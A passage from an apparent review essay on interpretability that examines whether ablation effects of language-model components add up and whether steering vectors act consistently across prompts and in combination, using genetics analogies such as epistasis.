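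Liu and colleagues explain the low figure within a layer by noting that all its neurons receive the same input, so ablating one can't change what another computes. They conclude that effects within a layer add exactly, which is too strong because later layers can still combine the two changes nonlinearly. The three rows in SmolLM2 are all in one layer, as are the two in DNABERT-2.

They also asked whether many small interactions add up to something important. For 184 pairs of neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs in Qwen3-4B, they summed the interactions on each prompt and compared the total with what the single-neuron effects had left unexplained. The correlations were 0.20 and 0.18, and they concluded that the interactions behave like noise and need no correction. But with only 16 prompts, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.6, so the test can't rule out a fairly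 large shared correction.

Effects can also add across positions in a sequence. In GENERator, a model that generates DNA sequences, removing one row raises the loss from 6.385 to 8.754. Removing the row's contribution only at the first position raises the loss to 8.722, and removing it everywhere else raises it to 6.386. These increases, 2.337 and 0.001, add up to nearly the full 2.369. Near-additivity is easy to get here because one of the two effects is almost zero.

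In Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, ablating several features together consistently has less effect than the sum of their individual effects. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated eight sets of three features, such as features related to cell division, and measured the effects on features in a later layer. Ablating pairs had 74% of the summed effect, and ablating triples had 59%. Of 5,000 effects from ablating triples, 94.1% were below the sum, 5.8% were close to it and 0.14% were above it. If this held generally, a researcher could correct an additive prediction by scaling it down, without measuring each interaction.

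Kendiukhov interprets the shortfall as redundancy, but the way effects are scaled might produce much of it. Elsewhere in the same study, Kendiukhov measures an effect as an average change divided by a standard deviation. Suppose two ablations each cause an average change of 1, with a standard deviation of 1 across cells, so each scores 1. If the changes add perfectly and vary independently, the two ablations together cause an average change of 2 with a standard deviation of √2. They then score 1.41, which is only 71% of the sum of their separate scores. For three ablations, the figure is 58%. The reported figures are close to these, at 74% and 59%, so the experiment needs repeating with the raw changes before it is treated as evidence of redundancy.

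### What to put in place of an ablated component

Researchers usually ablate a component by replacing its output with zero, its average, or its value on another input (resampling), and the choice can change the interactions they measure between components.

In a simple example, two heads each supply 3 to a later unit. The unit subtracts 4 from the total and outputs the result if positive and 0 otherwise, so it normally outputs 2. Across other inputs, each head supplies 1 half the time and 3 half the time, averaging 2.

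| Replacement | Loss without one head | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Resampled | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The network is the same in every row, and only what replaces the ablated heads' outputs differs. With zero, losing either head silences the unit, so losing the second changes nothing. With the average, the effects add exactly. With resampling, the loss depends on the values drawn. It is 2 unless both heads receive a 3, in which case it is 0. That happens a quarter of the time, so the loss averages 1.5.

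Each way of replacing an ablated component's output has a weakness. Zero may be far from anything the component normally outputs, so later layers receive an input unlike any they received in training. The average can have the same problem. For example, a head that outputs 1 and 3 equally often has an average of 2, which it never outputs. Resampling uses a real output from another input, but this brings in information from that input, so the measured effect depends on which input was used.

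The choice of replacement affects some conclusions more than others. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backups with several kinds of replacement. Ranking heads by growth in their effects put a backup above another head 94% of the time with zero, 97% with the average and 96% with resampling. Ranking them by ordinary single ablation gave 60%, 75% and 69%, so the simpler method's results depended more on the replacement.

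Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two ways of ablating feed-forward layers, replacing their outputs with averages or with resampled outputs, for six pairs of layers in the task about years. All six interactions kept their sign, but some changed noticeably in size. The one between layers 2 and 3 fell from 0.134 to 0.087. This was a mild test, because the averages and the resampled outputs came from the same set of prompts.

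The two teams disagree more about individual backups in GPT-2 small. Using resampling ablation, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups that most resemble the main heads had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were ablated. When the main heads were ablated, the effect of another backup, L10H2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from harming the task to helping it. Using zero ablation, Gong and colleagues found that the eight backups as a group became much more active. The difference in ablation method may explain the disagreement, but the teams also used different prompts and measures. Running both kinds of ablation on the same prompts would show whether the three heads with stable effects are backups.

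### Testing current models

Much of this evidence comes from small or old models. Researchers often study GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, because they know its circuit so well. The larger models in these studies mostly have a few billion parameters, and researchers have not mapped a backup circuit in any of them in similar detail. Current models could have more backups, because they have more components, or they could depend on a few irreplaceable components, as SmolLM2 does. The two ways of patching agree less in larger versions of GPT-2, which is a reason to expect more interaction in larger models, but this result comes from only two tasks.

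Measuring every pair of heads is practical in a medium-sized model. Gong and colleagues ablated each of the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B in turn on 48 prompts, which took about three minutes on one graphics processor. Repeating this with each head already removed would take about 51 hours, or half that if each pair were measured only once. For much larger models, researchers could test a random sample of pairs, plus pairs whose heads seem to do the same job.

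The more important test is to predict the effect of removing large sets, since people who want to eliminate a behavior will remove many components at once. Researchers could ablate a few thousand random sets of different sizes in a current model, using each kind of replacement, and fit three statistical models to most of the results. The first would add up one fitted effect per component, the second would pass that sum through a curve, and the third would include pairwise interactions. Researchers would then compare their predictions on held-back sets, including sets larger than any used in the fitting and sets of components with similar roles. If the curve did as well as the pairwise terms, most of the interaction would come from the scale on which the effect is measured. If the additive model failed only on components with similar roles, as the results from GPT-2 small suggest, researchers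 could group those components and add the effects of the groups. If the additive model also failed on random sets, they would have to test each combination before relying on it.

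## Whether a steering vector has the same effect in every context

Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, whereas ablation removes whatever a component computed on the current prompt. Researchers who use steering usually hope for the same effect each time. For many behaviors a steering vector works on average, but in one large test it moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of the questions. When researchers apply two vectors together, each trait usually comes out weaker than it does alone, though part of that weakening probably comes from badly chosen steering strengths rather than from interaction between the traits.

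### Making and applying a vector

A steering vector is usually computed from pairs of prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example for short-sightedness, in which a question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. A researcher runs the model on the question twice, once with the short-sighted answer filled in and once with the patient one, and records one layer's activations at the answer letter each time. The researcher then subtracts the patient answer's activations from the short-sighted answer's, and averages these differences over a few hundred questions to get the steering vector.

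Suppose a layer had only two activations, with means of (5, 2) for short-sighted answers and (1, 2) for patient ones. The steering vector is the difference between them, (4, 0). To steer, the researcher replaces the activations a with a + λs, where s is the vector and λ is the strength. With a strength of 0.5, (3, 7) becomes (5, 7) and (−2, 0) becomes (0, 0).

Steering adds the same vector to the model's activations on every prompt. The method therefore assumes that the same change is right for every prompt, and that the later layers respond to it in the same way whatever the starting activations. The second assumption holds exactly only if the later layers are linear. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) points out that any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough range. Success on prompts like the training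 prompts is therefore weak evidence about other prompts. Lewontin objected to the Taylor-series argument for additive gene effects on the same grounds.

### One vector on many questions

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors for 40 behaviors in two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b. For each two-choice question, they subtracted the model's score for the other answer from its score for the answer that shows the behavior. They then measured the slope of this difference as the vector's strength went from −1.5 to 1.5. Like a gene's average effect, the mean slope over many questions depends on the sample. The slopes varied widely between questions, and some were negative, meaning that adding the vector made the intended answer less likely. For several behaviors, almost half of the questions had negative slopes.

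A steering vector with no systematic effect would shift answers toward the behavior on about half of the questions and away from it on the rest, so a reversal rate near half mostly indicates that the vector failed. Reversals are more informative when a vector works well on average. In genetic terms, they are crossing norms of reaction, because the vector's effect changes direction, not just size. A change of scale therefore can't explain them.

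Some of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomized the answer labels when they made the vectors, but in one dataset the vector still worked better when the intended answer was labelled B, and in another when it was labelled A. Suppose a vector raises the score by 2 when the intended answer is A and lowers it by 1 when it is B. Its average effect is 0.5 if the labels are equally common, and the interaction term between vector and label is −1 − 2 = −3. Correcting for the model's preference for one letter wouldn't remove this interaction, because the label changes the vector's effect as well as the starting score.

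Average effects carried over to new instructions fairly well. When Tan and colleagues added text that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, the ranking of behaviors by steerability correlated with the original ranking at 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though the effects were weaker on average. Averages can agree while individual effects differ, as with common genetic variants across ancestries. Vectors also showed a weak tendency to transfer worse when the new instructions changed the model's unsteered behavior more, which is a problem for steering a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

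A steering vector's effect can also change with the task. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made vectors for 36 writing styles from short questions and used them on summaries and emails. A style with headers and sub-headers transferred poorly in both models, while the style of a tweet became much stronger. The comparison is rough because they used a different automated judge and a different scale for the new tasks.

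### What predicts an unreliable vector

Braun studied 36 of these behaviors in Llama 2-7B-Chat, making each vector from 250 questions and testing it on 500 others. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviors. For the six most steerable behaviors together, it was still 9.5% to 22.5%, depending on how Braun made the vectors.

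Two measurements on the training questions predicted which vectors would be unreliable. One is how closely the individual differences agree in direction with their average. Braun measures this by the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If two questions give differences of (4, 1) and (4, −1), their average is (4, 0), and its cosine with each is 0.97. If they give (4, 1) and (−4, 1), the first components cancel. The average is then (0, 1), which has a cosine of only 0.24 with each difference and is about a quarter as long. Similarly, Braun found that a typical difference in the model was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviors and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

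The other measurement, which Braun calls d′, is the distance between the means of the two kinds of answer along the steering direction, divided by their typical standard deviation. If the distributions are bell-shaped, about 2% of each group falls on the wrong side of the midpoint when d′ is 4, and about 31% when d′ is 1. Across the 36 behaviors, a higher d′ and better agreement in direction were both associated with larger average effects and fewer reversals.

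Braun argues that adding a constant vector is too simple an operation for many behaviors. If the model represents short-sightedness differently in questions about money and questions about health, no single direction will work for both. Braun attributes the problem to direction rather than strength because the lengths of the differences varied by similar proportions in steerable and unsteerable behaviors. This evidence is indirect, because the strength needed to change an answer also depends on how later layers respond, which the length of a difference doesn't measure. The results are also correlational, as Braun acknowledges.

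Braun also tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviors. Braun concludes that better training prompts can't fix the problem. On individual questions, however, the vectors' effects agreed much less, and some pairs had negatively correlated effects. One vector may therefore shift the answer to a question the wrong way while another shifts it the right way, so the question alone doesn't determine whether steering fails.

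### When context only moves the starting point

Some context dependence disappears when effects are measured in log-odds rather than probability. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards personas such as a narcissist while also giving it up to 128 example answers in character. They modelled the log-odds of an in-character answer as the sum of a constant, a term proportional to the steering strength and a term that grows with the number of examples, with no interaction term. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the fitted model's predictions correlated with the observed probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five personas.

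At a given strength, the vector therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds regardless of how many examples the prompt contains, but the resulting change in probability can vary greatly with the number of examples. This is global epistasis, where steering corresponds to the rare variant and the examples correspond to the polygenic score.

Bigelow and colleagues chose personas that they expected to respond well to both examples and steering, so their equation may fit other personas less well. The equation also has no term for the individual question, and it can be accurate for a persona as a whole even when the answers to some questions shift in the wrong direction.

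### Two vectors at once

Subbiah and colleagues also applied pairs of vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. An automated judge scored each trait from 0 to 100. A second score on the same scale measured the text's coherence, and they considered 75 the minimum acceptable. In every arrangement, the traits were weaker than with single vectors, by an average of 15.7 to 40.1 points, or roughly 22% to 52% of the single-vector score.

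| Method | Strength of each vector | Fall in trait score (Qwen, Llama) | Coherence (Qwen, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different layers | Full | 26.6, 18.9 | 40.5, 47.7 |
| Overlap removed, then added | Full | 28.5, 15.7 | 36.8, 56.0 |
| Average of the two | Half, if both use one layer | 29.9, 19.9 | 47.9, 65.0 |
| Equal lengths, averaged, layer 16 | One strength, shared | 40.1, 25.7 | 97.0, 94.5 |
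| Equal lengths, averaged, layer 20 | One strength, shared | 20.1, 22.7 | 75.9, 87.6 |

One trait often dominated the other, especially in the last two rows. With four vectors, most methods produced the intended traits weakly or not at all.

The methods that average the vectors change the strength of each vector as well as the number of vectors. This is like measuring each allele's effect in plants with two copies of it, then looking for epistasis in plants with one copy of each. The first two rows use both vectors at full strength. Subbiah and colleagues had tuned each vector for the strongest effect that kept the text coherent, so using two at full strength could easily push the activations too far, and the low coherence scores suggest that it did. None of the five arrangements compares the pair with the single vectors at strengths that suit both.

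The falls aren't interaction terms either. Suppose a vector for a concise tone raises a concision score by 10, and a vector for an expert tone lowers it by 4. If the effects add, the two together raise the score by 6. That is 4 less than with the concise vector alone, but the interaction term is 6 − (10 − 4) = 0. The same arithmetic applies in breeding to an allele that improves one trait and harms another.

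Such side effects are likely because trait vectors overlap. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) compared vectors for five tones in one layer of Llama-3.2-3B. The cosine was −0.45 between the concise and expert vectors and 0.46 between the casual and empathetic vectors. If each vector has length 1, adding the expert vector to the concise one reduces the total along the concise direction to 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, about half the intended amount. Adding the casual and empathetic vectors together gives 1.46 along each direction, nearly 50% more than intended.

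Unequal lengths make this cancellation worse. In another set of traits, Ghasemi and colleagues found that some vectors were up to 2.8 times as long as others. If the expert vector were 2.8 times as long as the concise one, the net push along the concise direction would be 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26, and the text would probably become less concise. Raising the coefficients can correct a simple cancellation (to about 1.8 on both vectors when their lengths are equal), but changing one vector's coefficient also changes the push along every direction it overlaps.

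Ghasemi and colleagues therefore rotate the activations instead of adding to them. Their method rotates the part of the activations that lies in the space spanned by the chosen traits towards a combined target, without changing its length. It doesn't change a word's activations if they already point towards all the chosen traits. In their own tests, rotation gave stronger and more balanced control than adding vectors.

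### The case for plain addition

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, argue that simply adding steering vectors has a worse reputation than it deserves. (A different Kang led the work on SPEX.) Earlier studies often added several vectors in one layer, although different attributes respond best in different layers. A vector that fails there may have been added in the wrong layer or at the wrong strength, so its failure is weak evidence that it conflicts with another vector.

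They tested this in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Steering the output language worked best in early layers and hardly at all in the latest layer they tried, while steering towards short answers worked best nearer the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B they therefore added the language vector in layer 6 at strength 4 and the conciseness vector in layer 14 at strength 6. The two vectors are nearly at right angles, so adding one should barely change the steering along the other's direction. Asked in English how vaccinations work, the steered model answered with a single line of ungrammatical German. In Qwen2.5-14B, most languages scored high on a combined measure of language, brevity and relevance.

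If this is right, much of the interference in other studies comes from how the steering was configured. But the language and conciseness results support it only partly. Steering with both vectors did worse on average than asking the model for a short answer in the target language, and its success varied more between languages. Kang and colleagues link this to a slight overlap between the two vectors in later layers, mainly for languages that need more tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes). The overlap appears after the layers where they add the vectors, so it can explain the problem only indirectly.

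Their length measure suggests a simpler explanation. They count tokens and compare the steered answer with a baseline answer. Suppose the baseline is in English and has 400 tokens. A 100-token English answer is 75% shorter, but the same answer in a language that needs twice as many tokens has 200 and is only 50% shorter. The conciseness vector would have worked equally well in both languages. On a logarithmic scale of length, the effects of the vector and the language would add.

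### Letting the context set the strength

Kang and colleagues concede that the best strength may vary with context. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues had already built a method on this idea in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026). They keep the direction fixed and calculate the strength from the model's current activations. In a later version, they calculate it with a formula called a gate, w·h + b, where h is the activations and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A gate for German might set the strength to 6 while the text is still in English and to 1 once it has switched to German. Hsu and colleagues report that their method consistently beat a fixed strength across many tests and models.

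Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, extended it to several vectors. They used nine models, nine languages and 14 behavioral directions, such as formal, informal, funny and serious. For single vectors, gates beat a constant strength in every model, by 1.3 to 21.9 points out of 100. The gap was wider for the 126 combinations of a language and a behavior:

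| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Second gate trained with the first already active | 78.3 |
| Asking for both in the prompt | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Constant strength | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |

Gates trained separately respond to the text but are never trained with the other vector present, and they gain 15.2 points over a constant strength. Training them together adds another 17.7 points. The first gain suggests an effect of background and the second an interaction between the vectors, but some of the second gain may instead come from the additional training on answers that show both attributes.

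The low score for constant strength also does not refute Kang and colleagues. The case for plain addition depends on choosing a layer for each attribute, but Gurgurov and colleagues applied each vector with the same strength in every layer.

Overlap between the vectors explains little of the gap. Gurgurov and colleagues divided the length of the combined push by the sum of the two separate lengths. Two equal pushes at right angles would give 0.71. In Llama-3.1-8B the ratio was 0.74 for constant strength and 0.79 for jointly trained gates, so the pushes cancelled little under either method. The strengths changed more. After joint training, the two gates were active together much more often or more strongly, and they had the same sign in only 39% of cases, compared with 71% before. When the signs differ, the gates add one vector and subtract the other.

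Gates also reduced general knowledge less than constant vectors did. In two Llama models, average accuracy on standard tests was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with two jointly trained gates and 41.6% with two constant vectors.

Achieving these gains means giving up much of the simplicity that makes an additive description attractive. Constant strengths for nine languages and 14 behaviors amount to 23 numbers. A gate has a weight for every activation in every layer, and joint training produces a new pair of gates for each of the 126 combinations. However, Gurgurov and colleagues found that the gates also worked for some languages not used in training, so a researcher may not need new ones for every case.

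### Telling a bad strength from a real interaction

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) says that steering strength is usually tuned ad hoc, and that too little steering does nothing useful while too much degrades the output. A test at one strength therefore can't show why a second vector weakens the effect of the first. The scores below are invented.

| Strength of vector A | A alone | With B, strength badly chosen | With B, real interaction |
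|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 70 | 25 |
| 2 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

A researcher who had tuned A to a strength of 2 would see the score fall in both cases. In the third column, B acts like one more unit of A, so lowering A to 1 restores the full 70. The interaction term at a fixed strength is nonzero, but a single curve applied to the total push accounts for all of it. In the last column, no strength of A restores the lost effect.

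To tell these apart in a real model, researchers could test both vectors at seven strengths each, in all 49 combinations, on several hundred questions. They would need a sensible unit of strength. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) supplies one by scaling the vector to the change that a different prompt produces in the model's activations. In each run, researchers should record both traits and the coherence of the text, so that one vector's side effects on the other's trait aren't mistaken for interaction.

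The scale needs care as well. Adding two large effects can predict more than the maximum possible. According to *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (2026), pharmacologists who test pairs of drugs commonly avoid this by multiplying what each drug leaves undone, much as yeast geneticists multiply the fitnesses of single mutants. For questions with two answers, log-odds are a better choice. Researchers could then calculate the interaction term at each pair of strengths. (The statistician Frank Yates, whose definition *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) recounts, used half of it.)

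Researchers would fit one curve to a weighted sum of the two strengths on most of the combinations, then use it to predict the rest. If the curve predicted them as well as a model with separate interaction terms, and some pair of strengths restored both traits in coherent text, the earlier failures would be due to poorly chosen strengths. If the interaction terms were still needed and no pair of strengths restored both traits, the vectors would in fact interact.

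The same runs would test single vectors, because they include every strength of A without B. If A shifts the answer to a question the wrong way at one strength but the right way at another, changing the strength would fix the problem. If A shifts the answer the wrong way at every positive strength, the vector points in the wrong direction for that question. A gate could still correct the answer by making the strength negative, but the researcher could no longer say that adding the vector promotes the behavior.
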